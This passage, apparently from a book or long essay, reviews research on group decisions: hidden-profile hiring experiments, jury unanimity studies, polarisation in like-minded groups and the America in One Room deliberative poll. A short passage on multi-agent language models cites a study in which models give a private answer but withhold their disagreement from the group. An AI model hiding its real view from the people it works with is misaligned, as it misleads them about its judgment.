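Lorge and Solomon used the same formula for the chance that a group includes somebody who can solve a puzzle, which shows why extra members help with puzzles. When facts are scattered among the members, an extra member makes the group more likely to mention what everybody knows, but no more likely to mention a fact that only one person knows.

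The formula fits at least one experiment fairly well. Abele and colleagues report that groups of six mentioned 21% of the facts that only one member had, and 70% of those that all six had. If p is 0.21, the formula predicts 76% for the common facts. The observed figure may be a little lower because the formula assumes that members forget facts independently, while some facts are dull enough for all six to forget.

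With p at 0.3, Karen will hear on average 1.2 of the four facts about Price that only Irene or Jack knows. She has a 24% chance of hearing none of them, in which case she still prefers Quinn, and a 41% chance of hearing one, which leaves her undecided. She hears enough to prefer Price only in the remaining 35% of cases. So the committee could easily hire Quinn even if nobody slanted what they said.

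But people slant what they say. Stasser and Titus expected members to mention facts that support the candidate they prefer, partly because those facts come to mind more easily and partly because people feel they ought to argue for their choice. In a hidden profile, this slant also works against the best candidate.

Members may also hesitate to mention a fact that nobody else can confirm. Abele and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parks and Cowlin, in which groups were more likely to mention such facts when they had the records in front of them. Stasser and Titus had collected the descriptions before the discussion, so their students had to rely on memory. A committee that can check the files during its discussion may do somewhat better.

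Abele and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which senior business executives on a leadership course ranked four candidates for president of a division of a fictional company. The executives chose what to read from a database too large to finish in the time they had, and met the next day. Common facts again came up more often, but for a different reason. A fact's popularity among executives in general predicted whether a group discussed it. The number of group members who had read a fact predicted whether the group repeated it, and repeated facts were more likely to appear in the group's written summary.

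In laboratory studies, the experimenter decides who knows which facts, so the number of members who know a fact isn't evidence that it's important. When people choose their own reading, many of them may know a fact because it matters, so a committee that spends most of its time on widely known facts isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Repeating what everyone knows seems to do little to improve a group's decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts all three members knew, but only how much they discussed the other facts affected how well they chose.

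Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, a meta-analysis of 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more common facts, which every member knew, than unique facts, which only one member knew (a difference of two standard deviations). Groups whose members held different facts were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the facts. If that is a ratio of odds, about a third of groups with split facts would solve a task that 80% of fully informed groups solve. Groups decided better when they mentioned more of their unique facts. The share of the conversation spent on those facts mattered less, as did the medium. Groups that communicated by computer did about as well as groups that met in person.

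### From hearing a fact to using it

Even if Irene mentions that Price speaks Polish, the others may forget it, because after a discussion people remember facts that everyone already knew better than facts that one person contributed. They also tend to judge the shared facts more accurate and relevant, since several people can vouch for them. Gigone and Hastie (1993) found that some groups exchanged enough facts to choose well but gave the newly learned ones little weight.

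Members may also discount a new fact because it contradicts the preference they came with. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested this on individuals instead of groups. Each person read part of the evidence about some job candidates, then a transcript of an invented discussion in which the members shared every fact but made no decision. Few of those whose first facts had been misleading chose the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their first preference as better evidence than facts against it, and this bias helped explain why they kept their choice.

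In the transcript, however, the invented members confirmed one another's common facts, so readers might have been following the apparent agreement. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) separated the two explanations in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*. In their first experiment, the full evidence favoured Candidate A for a professorship, the facts the invented colleagues confirmed favoured B, and the facts some participants began with favoured C. After reading everything, 58% of those participants still chose C, 23% chose A and 19% chose B.

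Their second experiment used plain lists of facts instead of a transcript.

| Procedure | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| One person reads a single complete list, then chooses | 87% of 15 people |
| One person reads three colleagues' lists together, then chooses | 78% of 18 people |
| One person reads one list and chooses, then reads the other two and chooses again | 25% of 16 people |
| Three people each read one list and choose, then discuss and decide together | 7% of 15 groups |

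The people in the second and third rows read the same three lists. The main difference is that those in the third row had already chosen a candidate after the first list. The experimenters had also called that list "your information", and people may trust their own information more, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 78% to 25%.

These figures give a rough idea of how a group would do if its members shared every fact. If each member has a 25% chance of seeing the best candidate's merits after hearing everything, 58% of three-person groups will include at least one member who sees them, and 16% will include a majority who do. So even groups that shared everything and always followed a correct member would fail in about four cases out of ten. The 25% comes from only four people out of 16, so these estimates could be well off, but they suggest that sharing more facts will not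 be enough.

This bias need not be dishonest. People may check a surprising fact more closely than one that fits what they already think, and closer checking turns up more weaknesses. A committee member who hears that her favourite candidate dislikes interruptions in lectures might ask who said so and whether it matters, but ask nothing when she hears that the same candidate is helpful to colleagues.

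Other members can strengthen the effect of early preferences. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*, found that members of a majority were more biased than others in judging facts that only one person had held. A newer and smaller meta-analysis, *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, combines nine of its authors' own studies of individual decisions to see whether the effect differs between women and men.

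Finally, a group may stop before weighing any facts because its members compare preferences and find that they agree. Gigone and Hastie thought that groups often use discussion to negotiate between the opinions members bring. In an experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, one group whose members all preferred the same candidate chose him without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Three other groups that started in agreement discussed some facts, but none about the best candidate.

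### Committees that begin by disagreeing

If early agreement cuts discussion short, early disagreement might prolong it. Stasser and Titus expected this, so they tried to divide some groups between B and C, but those groups did no better than the rest. Their test may have been too weak. They tried to shape members' preferences through the facts they gave them, but according to a later calculation, the actual preferences matched the plan in at most 15 of the 57 groups.

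In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001), groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. None of the groups that began in agreement chose the best candidate, and only 5% of those that began with a two-to-one split did, but 50% succeeded when all three members preferred different candidates. Every group with a three-way split included someone who already favored the best candidate, so the gain could have come from that person's support instead of from the disagreement.

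Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this problem in 2006 by adding a fourth candidate. Students acted as an airline's hiring committee and chose a long-haul pilot. The best candidate, C, had seven good points and three bad ones, while the other three each had four good points and six bad ones. But each member knew only four good points and two bad ones about each of the weaker candidates, and three good points and three bad ones about C.

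The students first chose a candidate alone. The experimenters then put them into groups of three according to their choices, collected their notes and told them that each member knew some facts the others did not. They also told them that one candidate was clearly the best given all the evidence. The experimenters entered members of successful groups into a prize draw. The results cover 135 groups.

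| How the group started | Chose the best candidate | Average discussion | Facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 100% | not analysed | not analysed |
| All three preferred the same weaker candidate | 7% | 15 minutes | 54% |
| Two preferred one weaker candidate, the third another | 28% | 24 minutes | 69% |
| Each preferred a different weaker candidate | 25% | 27 minutes | 73% |
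| Two preferred a weaker candidate, the third the best one | 65% | 23 minutes | 66% |
| Two preferred different weaker candidates, the third the best one | 59% | 28 minutes | 75% |

In the third and fourth rows, every member was wrong at the start. Even so, 12 of the 46 groups that started in disagreement found the best candidate, compared with 2 of the 28 that started in agreement. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). If it is real, none of Laughlin's schemes can explain it, because they all assume that some member already has the answer the group adopts.

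Three Nebraska groups also solved the four-card problem though no member had solved it alone. A student there might have found the answer by thinking again, but that would help a member of the airline committee much less, because they would still know three good points and three bad ones about C. About one person in nine preferred C even on partial facts, so a few members might have switched to C without help, but most needed to learn something from the others.

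Groups did much better if one member supported C from the start, and 26 of these 42 groups chose him. At first that member could not prove that C was best, because her own facts did not show it. Under majority rule, C would have had no chance in the groups where the other two members agreed with each other. If each member's preference had been equally likely to win, C would have won a third of the time. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues conclude that as members share what they know, a question of judgment can become one whose answer they can demonstrate to one another. This is close to Moshman and Geil's claim that groups build arguments their members could not build alone, but here we know which facts each person brought.

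Supporters seem to have helped mainly by keeping C in the discussion. Groups with a supporter mentioned 77% of the facts about him. Groups that disagreed but had no supporter mentioned 58%, and groups that started in agreement mentioned 46%. Once the researchers allowed for how much each group talked about C, disagreement made no further difference to the outcome. But a group that is starting to favour a candidate will talk about him more, so some of the extra discussion may have been a result of the group's shift towards C rather than a cause of it.

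Disagreement also helped members learn. Each member lacked 16 facts that the other two held between them, so a group had 48 chances for somebody to learn something new. Groups that started in agreement used about five of those chances, and groups that started in disagreement used between nine and ten, which is still only about a fifth.

In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) draw a general model from this research, in which a group needs to be thorough and unbiased both when it discusses facts and when its members think about them. In the airline experiment, disagreement increased thoroughness more than it reduced bias. Appointing a critic may also help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, devil's advocate groups chose better than free discussion groups, though there was more ill feeling among their members.

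These results make it hard to say whether committee members should rank the candidates before they meet. The rankings show the chair whether members disagree, and disagreement is useful. But choosing early also makes people discount what they hear later, and if they all choose the same weaker candidate, the group will probably fail to pick the best one. Neither Schulz-Hardt and colleagues nor Faulmüller and colleagues tested groups whose members held different facts and had not yet chosen anyone. If such groups did well, it would be best for members to pool their facts before ranking the candidates.

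### Facts that matter only together

In most of these experiments, a group that shared all its facts could find the best candidate by counting. Other decisions also require members to work out what the facts mean when combined. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a task in which four people must choose where to evacuate residents. Everyone knows that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One person knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck.

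Group members can rule out West City only by connecting the river with the dam, and East Town only by connecting the truck with the fire. North Hill is the right choice because the road there is still open. Across three tasks of this kind, discussion raised the share of people who were right from 12.5% to 38.5%, still well below the 60.4% among people who had all the facts from the start.

Li and colleagues gave the same three tasks to groups of GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025. Its accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Across 15 models from that period and a larger set of 65 tasks, groups with split facts averaged 30.1% and single models with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The 80.7% is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept most tasks only if GPT-4.1 could usually solve them with all the facts. Unlike the people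 who read every fact and kept their first choice, the models used facts well once they had them. When each model had to reveal everything in its first message, two models reached 93% and 98% on a subset of 18 tasks. A less demanding procedure raised GPT-4.1 from 4% to 80%. Each model shared one or two facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong before the vote. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each model gives a private answer as well as the one it publishes to its group, and groups benefit less from discussion when members withhold their disagreement. Li and colleagues did not try their procedure on people, who might share the facts just as readily but would still have to give up the candidate they first preferred.

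## Mock juries that start from the evidence or from a vote

Jurors all sit through the same trial, so they don't share the hiring committee's problem of facts known to only one member. But they can make the same mistake of comparing preferences before reviewing the evidence. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), the psychologists Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington described two ways for a jury to proceed. An evidence-driven jury puts off voting while its members work out together what happened, and turns to the possible verdicts late. A verdict-driven jury votes early and then argues in factions, each defending a verdict.

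Suppose a man says he stabbed another in self-defence because the victim came at him with a razor, but a medical examiner found the razor closed in the victim's back pocket. An evidence-driven jury would first ask whether the razor was ever out, then what that means for self-defence. In a verdict-driven jury, jurors who favour a murder verdict would bring up the closed razor, those who favour acquittal an earlier threat, and nobody would have to fit the two facts into one story. The difference resembles Maier's contrast between problem-solving and selling.

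### Sixty-nine juries and one film

The razor comes from the trial that Hastie, Penrod and Pennington used. They filmed actors, two attorneys and a sitting judge re-enacting a real murder case, and showed the film to 828 people from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties. The defendant, Frank Johnson, had quarrelled with Alan Caldwell in a bar one afternoon and killed him outside it that night. Jurors could choose first-degree murder (planned), second-degree murder (with malice but not planned), manslaughter (without malice, for example in the heat of passion) or not guilty.

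Each person privately noted a preferred verdict, and the researchers then filmed the discussions of 69 juries of twelve. A third of the juries needed a unanimous vote for a verdict, a third needed ten votes and a third needed eight. Saltzburg (1985) reproduces the main results in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*.

| | All 12 must agree | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
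| Average discussion | 138 minutes | 103 minutes | 75 minutes |
| First-degree murder | 0 juries | 5 | 1 |
| Second-degree murder | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Manslaughter | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| No verdict (hung jury) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Jurors still opposed at the verdict, on average | 0 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Juries that could decide by majority also voted sooner and discussed the evidence and the law less thoroughly. Their large factions grew faster and members of their small factions spoke less, though these juries were only slightly more likely to be verdict-driven. The researchers assigned the voting rule at random, but each jury chose its own style, so the experiment is much better evidence about the effects of rules than of styles.

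### Why a demand for agreement can prolong an argument

Requiring unanimity may keep jurors arguing longer, even though it sounds like pressure to agree. In 1972, when the Supreme Court let states convict on ten or even nine votes out of twelve, two justices disagreed about how this would affect debate. Justice White thought a majority would outvote a minority only after reasoned discussion had stopped changing minds. Justice Douglas thought jurors would stop debating once they had enough votes. Moss (1984), in *Book Review*, concludes that the Massachusetts juries behaved more as Douglas expected. The Court has since overruled the decision about ten votes, as Salwin Law's *Supreme Court Requires Unanimous Jury Verdicts* explains, and state juries must now be unanimous to convict.

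If eight votes are enough for a verdict, the other four jurors cannot block it once eight agree. The majority then has no practical reason to answer their objections, and the four have little to gain by raising them. If all twelve must agree, any juror can block the verdict, so the majority has to find out what the last doubter is worried about.

The juries that had to be unanimous kept deliberating after a smaller quorum would have let them stop. They made 27% of their requests for further instructions, a quarter of their corrections of errors and a third of their remarks about reasonable doubt after their largest faction had reached eight members. More than 30% of these juries did not end with the verdict that those eight had favoured. Even if that includes all three hung juries, at least four juries reached a different verdict.

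People in an experiment might care less about a minority's objections than real jurors do. In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) analysed films of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors can return a verdict. Most argued seriously, and 33 reached unanimous verdicts, though the law did not require it. One jury had seven votes for a modest award but kept trying to persuade the eighth juror, and applauded when she agreed.

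Other juries did what Douglas feared. The foreperson of one jury told an outvoted member, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you." In another case, the jury had to decide whether a property owner was responsible for an injury at a dangerous spot. The majority thought he was not, because he hadn't believed the spot was dangerous. The one dissenter correctly pointed out that the owner's belief didn't matter if the spot really was dangerous. The jury stopped discussing the legal instruction on this point when a vote showed that the majority could reach a verdict without the dissenter.

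Judges in the Arizona cases recorded how they would have decided, and they agreed with the jury in about 80% of the unanimous cases that could be compared. In 14 comparable cases with outvoted jurors, they sided with the majority eight times and with the dissenters six times. Judges can be wrong, but this split makes it hard to dismiss the dissenters as unreasonable.

Outvoted jurors rated how thoroughly their jury had considered everyone's views at 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.8 for jurors in the winning majorities and 6.2 for jurors on unanimous juries. Disappointment could explain the outvoted jurors' rating, but not why the winners also gave lower ratings than unanimous jurors. The split juries may have had more divisive cases, although their members did not rate those cases as closer or harder.

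### Longer, but not broader

A newer experiment, the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, gives less support to requiring unanimity. In 2018 researchers showed 64 mock juries a film of an assault or rape trial and let them deliberate for up to 90 minutes. Half had to reach a unanimous verdict, and the other half needed a simple majority, as real Scottish juries do. The juries that had to be unanimous talked for 54 minutes on average and the others for 37. Members of the unanimous juries felt more influential, and those who reached a verdict were more confident in it (87% against 76%). But they did not discuss more of the evidence, and their discussion of the law was no more extensive or accurate.

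The results may differ from those in Massachusetts because a one-hour film has fewer points to discover than a three-hour one, so even a short discussion may cover most of them. The extra 17 minutes might then have gone into repeating arguments or persuading the last few jurors. The Scottish researchers counted issues, so a jury that went over the same issue more carefully would not have scored higher.

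The Scottish results also partly support White. Of the 32 juries that needed only a simple majority, 26 began with a majority for acquittal, so most could have finished almost at once, but the shortest discussion lasted 14 minutes.

Both experiments used volunteers, so their participants may differ from real jurors, most of whom are not volunteers. In a survey reported in Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths*, 87% of 1,175 jurors said they would have opted out of jury service if they could. This objection is weaker for the Massachusetts study, because its participants had already been summoned to court and 75% to 85% of those asked agreed to take part.

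### Were the harsh verdicts mistakes?

All six verdicts of first-degree murder came from juries that could decide by majority. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington considered these verdicts too harsh for the facts, and the legal experts they consulted agreed. Even if the decision rule had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 13 chance that none of the six came from a jury that had to be unanimous.

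The juries that needed ten votes also began with more supporters of first-degree murder (28%, against 21% in the unanimous juries). To allow for this, the researchers compared only juries that started with at least four supporters. None of the five unanimous juries convicted on that charge, but four of the eleven that needed ten votes did. That gap would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so it is weak evidence.

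Saltzburg, a law professor, doubts that the case had a correct verdict. He gives a reasonable argument for each of the four options and points out that the experts may have taken their view from the original trial's verdict of second-degree murder. He also suspects that unanimous juries reach that verdict by compromise. The need for unanimity can't be the main reason for the verdict, because 13 of the 23 juries under each rule chose it.

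Saltzburg has a better objection to the instructions. Most of the jurors had probably served before and knew that juries normally have to be unanimous. When the judge told them that eight or ten votes were enough, they may have thought the researchers wanted them to stop there. He would have added an instruction to keep listening to the minority, which might have removed much of the difference between the rules.

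Moss reports that all the juries that chose first-degree murder had seriously misunderstood the judge's definitions, and suggests that longer discussion might have corrected the mistakes. Ellsworth (1989), in *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, gives a reason to doubt this. She showed 18 mock juries a slightly shortened version of the same film, with instructions based on California law, and studied their first hour of discussion. The juries corrected most of their mistakes about the facts, and by the end of the hour none still held a wrong view of an important fact. But when they changed their minds about a point of law, they went from wrong to right 52% of the time and from right to wrong 48% of the time.

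Ellsworth's jurors defended correct opinions about the facts, but on the law they tended to believe whoever sounded surest. This fits Laughlin's conditions for a demonstrable answer. Anyone can reason about whether a dying man would fold up a razor and put it in his pocket, but a juror who has only heard the definition of malice read aloud cannot tell which juror's version of it is right.

### What the first vote predicts

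If juries reason together, some should reach verdicts that differ from the majority's first vote. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel argued that this seldom happens. They compared jurors' reports of the first vote with the final verdict and found that the initial majority lost in only about one case in ten. They likened deliberation to the liquid that develops a photograph, bringing out a picture that is already there.

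More recent figures from real criminal trials are similar. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, used questionnaires from nearly 3,500 jurors in four American cities. Juries convicted 89% of the time when a substantial majority, such as eight of twelve, voted to convict on the first ballot, and acquitted 87% of the time when a substantial majority first voted to acquit.

Laughlin's majority scheme predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that minorities gave way to pressure. Twelve people who have heard the same strong evidence will mostly reach the same view, and those who missed something can learn it from the others. The majority's view is also evidence in itself. If each juror, judging independently, has a 60% chance of being right, and both verdicts are equally likely at the start, then in an eight-to-four split the odds that the eight are right are (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about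 five to one. It is reasonable for a juror to switch for that reason, although the real odds are lower if a misleading witness has fooled several jurors in the same way.

Much of the persuasion may also happen before the first ballot because, as Diamond and colleagues point out, juries often talk for a good while before they vote. In the Massachusetts experiment, the researchers recorded jurors' preferences before anyone spoke, and only about a quarter favoured second-degree murder. By chance, we would expect about one of the 69 juries to start with seven or more supporters of that verdict, yet 39 juries returned it. Most of those majorities must have formed during the discussion, through persuasion or compromise between harsher and milder views.

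The best evidence of conformity is what jurors say privately afterwards. Waters and Hans asked jurors what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury." About one in ten (351 of 3,497) would have decided differently from their jury. Of these, 269 had gone along with the verdict and 82 had held out until the jury hung. At least one dissenter sat on 38% of juries. A unanimity rule can therefore prolong the argument and still hide remaining disagreement that a majority rule would leave in the open.

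Some jurors may have answered that question with the verdict they favoured before the discussion, or the one they would have preferred if the law had been different. The survey also doesn't show how many of the jurors who agreed with the verdict had changed their minds.

Jurors in the minority were more likely to hold out for acquittal than for conviction. Among jurors whose juries leaned the other way, 35% of those who privately favoured acquittal held out, compared with 12.5% of those who favoured conviction. In Scotland, five of the six unanimous-rule juries that began with a majority for guilty failed to reach a verdict, compared with one of the 25 that began with a majority for acquittal. The size of the majority is therefore not all that matters. Jurors who favour acquittal have an argument that the others lack, because they need only a reasonable doubt. But Waters and Hans found that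 large majorities prevailed about equally often whether they favoured conviction or acquittal, so this advantage may matter mainly when a jury is closely divided or the evidence is balanced, as it was by design in Scotland.

### When to take the vote

Half of Ellsworth's 18 juries voted almost at once. The others put off voting, and four of them had still not voted when the hour ended. The juries that waited talked more, brought out more facts and spent more time on the important issues, as Hastie, Penrod and Pennington would expect, but they did not spend more time on the law. The juries that voted early had slightly better organised discussions, because jurors in the middle often began by asking those with extreme verdicts to explain themselves.

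Among real jurors, too, those who privately agreed with their verdict reported later first votes, on average, than those who disagreed. On a scale from 1 (the jury first voted right at the start) to 6 (only at the very end), jurors who agreed averaged 3.1, dissenters who went along 2.8, and dissenters who held out 2.5. The link remained when Waters and Hans controlled for how hard jurors found the evidence and how fair they thought the law was.

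In both studies the juries chose when to vote, so cause and effect could be reversed in either one. Jurors who sense a dispute may call a vote to find out how serious it is, and juries that talk more may take longer to reach a vote. A judge could test this by randomly assigning some juries to review the evidence before voting and others to vote first. If early votes cause the harm, the juries that vote first should discuss fewer facts and leave more members privately unconvinced, even when both groups work under the same rule for reaching a verdict.

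## Citizens discussing contested politics

Citizens who discuss immigration or same-sex unions disagree partly about which considerations matter, and they have no instructions to follow, whereas lawyers can argue about whether a jury's verdict fitted the evidence and the judge's instructions. In one type of study, people talked only with others who mostly agreed with them, and their views became more extreme. In another, a random sample of voters received balanced information and talked across party lines, and supporters of different parties moved closer together.

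### Like-minded groups in Colorado

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie used the first design with 63 people from two Colorado cities. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. If each of these six shifts had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six going towards the group's own side would have been one in 64. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the same people discussed all three issues. Disagreement within the groups fell significantly, while the division between the two cities grew. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even anonymous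 statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, so people were not just performing for the group.

Psychologists call this group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. It differs from conforming to the group's average. Suppose six people rate a climate treaty at 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10. If they all conform to the average, they end at 7.5, and their disagreement disappears but the group as a whole is no more extreme. The Colorado groups became both more uniform and more extreme, so conformity to the average can explain only the first change.

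### One-sided arguments and the wish to measure up

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers two explanations for the shift. The first is that a like-minded group has a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose a question has 12 good, equally strong arguments on each side, so that a fully informed person would be neutral. Each person who leans in favour has a one in three chance of knowing each argument for, and a one in twelve chance of knowing each argument against. If they all say everything they know, the formula for how often facts come up in hiring committees gives these averages.

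| People sharing what they know | Arguments for | Arguments against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 in favour |
| 6 | 11 | 5 | 6 in favour |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 2 in favour |
| Everything known | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If the six add up the arguments they have heard, each becomes more strongly in favour and ends further from the view that full information would support. Nobody has lied, given way or accepted a bad argument, but the group's argument-driven decision is still misleading because its members' arguments were a skewed sample of those that exist. The example depends on people adding arguments up. Someone who went by the ratio of arguments for to arguments against would become less sure, since it falls from four to one to about two to one.

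The second explanation, social comparison, does not depend on arguments. A woman who rates the treaty at 8 may think she cares more about the environment than most people. When she finds that everyone else in the room is also at 8, she moves to 9 to keep that view of herself. Others do the same, and the average rises. Her anonymous answer may also move, because the comparison has changed how she sees her own position, so the Colorado results fit both explanations.

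*Reasoning Is for Arguing* explains that the argumentative theory also predicts a shift of this kind. No such shift occurred in the Argentine logic exercises about abortion, but those exercises had correct answers.

Like-minded groups don't always polarise on politics. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) randomly assigned Finns with permissive or restrictive views on immigration to like-minded or mixed groups, all of which followed rules for fair discussion. People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even in the like-minded groups. In another Finnish experiment, about the status of the Swedish language, like-minded groups tended to polarise when they had no rules or facilitator, and having both reduced the tendency. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee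 organisation, and discussion moved like-minded groups towards a fair split. Something besides shared opinions therefore probably contributed to the polarisation in Colorado.

### America in One Room

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time and good information. The organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss the issues, and then survey them again.

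*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas. Their briefing, checked by experts with opposing views, gave the strongest arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. They talked in groups of about 13 with moderators trained to hide their own opinions, and each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 filled in the same questionnaires without attending.

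The design works against both of Sunstein's mechanisms. The briefing and the panels supply arguments from both sides. The groups never vote or try to agree, and people give their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, so they have less reason to adjust their opinions to fit the group.

Fishkin and colleagues looked mainly at 26 proposals on which most Democrats were on one side, most Republicans were on the other, and at least 15% of each party had given the most extreme answer. The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26. The change was significant in 19 of these cases, counting one where both parties ended up on the same side. The table gives five examples on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

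| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 to 2.39 | 7.05 to 4.72 | 3.75 to 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 to 8.56 | 4.24 to 6.15 | 2.92 to 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 to 6.34 | 3.26 to 2.57 | 5.05 to 3.77 |
| Give every child a government bond | 6.82 to 3.51 | 2.68 to 1.35 | 4.14 to 2.16 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 to 6.49 | 4.61 to 4.58 | 1.74 to 1.91 |

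In the first four examples, both parties moved in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle. They moved towards the Democrats' position on refugees and trade, and towards the Republicans' on wages and bonds. Democrats became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, so they polarised relative to where they started, but the gap shrank because Republicans moved further. We would expect this pattern if people were hearing good arguments that their own side rarely makes. We would also expect it if the briefing or the experts had favoured one side on some issues, although people of different views had checked the materials for balance.

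Among the people who began at 0 or 10, the two parties moved closer on all 26 proposals. This alone is limited evidence that discussion brought them together, because someone who starts at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards. The comparison with the control group is a better test, because the same limit applies to its members, and the difference between the groups was also significant on all 26.

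People also warmed towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

### Who came and what lasted

Going to Dallas took up a long weekend, so people who agreed to go may differ from those who only answer questionnaires. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compares the participants with a control group that only answered questionnaires. The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among the participants, and fewer of them were white or owned their homes. They were also more liberal, starting 0.33 points below the control group on a score that averages the 26 proposals from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The weekend moved their average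 by only 0.27 points, partly because a shift to the right on the economy offset shifts to the left elsewhere. But participants were no more inclined than the control group to think that their opponents had good reasons, so they don't seem to have been unusually open-minded.

These differences don't undermine the comparison of each person's opinions before and after, but they do matter for the later results. Ten months after the event, participants' opinions had largely returned to where they started. On immigration, the average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 during the weekend but had risen to 4.01 by then. After Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for changes in the control group, there seemed to be no lasting effects on policy opinions. Feelings towards the other party had also cooled again.

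They reply that such a poll is meant to advise governments about what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that memories fade as people return to their usual news and friends. That is a reasonable defence of the poll as a source of advice. It is weaker support for the idea that participants had accepted the reasons, since people who accept the reasons for a view should be able to hold it without the group. However, the participants had just lived through a fierce election campaign, and some may have changed their minds again because of new arguments.

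Voting intentions differed more. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the weekend made people more engaged as citizens. Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. But they also started out more liberal and better educated than the control group, so they would probably have favoured Biden more anyway. When Fishkin and colleagues predicted each participant's vote from their characteristics before the event, the predictions were about right for most people and underestimated support for Biden mainly among those slightly left of centre. They estimate that the shift in policy opinions during the weekend raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about two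 percentage points.

### Which ingredient changes minds?

Participants in Dallas read a briefing, heard experts, and talked and ate with strangers for three days. Any of these might have changed their opinions. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all, which suggests that discussion matters.

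Discussion brings people into contact as well as exposing them to arguments. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News (2021) that people "began to see one another as human beings" and developed empathy. Psychologists have long found that contact reduces prejudice, especially when the two sides meet as equals and cooperate on a shared task, as the small groups did when they wrote questions for the experts. Some of this effect still comes from reasons. A Republican who learns what deportation would do to another member's cousin has learned a relevant fact, but if she changes her answer only because she has come to like that member, she has not been given a reason to change it.

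Transcripts can help separate the influence of argument from the wish to agree. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 online groups at a 2021 event involving 38 American colleges. When members spoke in favour of a proposal, their group's opinions tended to move towards it, and the link was stronger when they gave reasons or examples. Members who had not spoken on the topic moved too, though slightly less. Whether a statement added something new to the discussion made no comparable difference, which fits poorly with the idea that people shift because they hear arguments they didn't know. However, groups were not randomly assigned to give reasons, so a group that was already warming to a proposal may have found more to say for it.

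These groups met online, and an automated moderator limited each turn to 45 seconds. Groups can evidently change their opinions without meeting in person or having a human moderator, but the event had no control group, so it's unclear how much of the change came from talking.

### Measuring reason without a right answer

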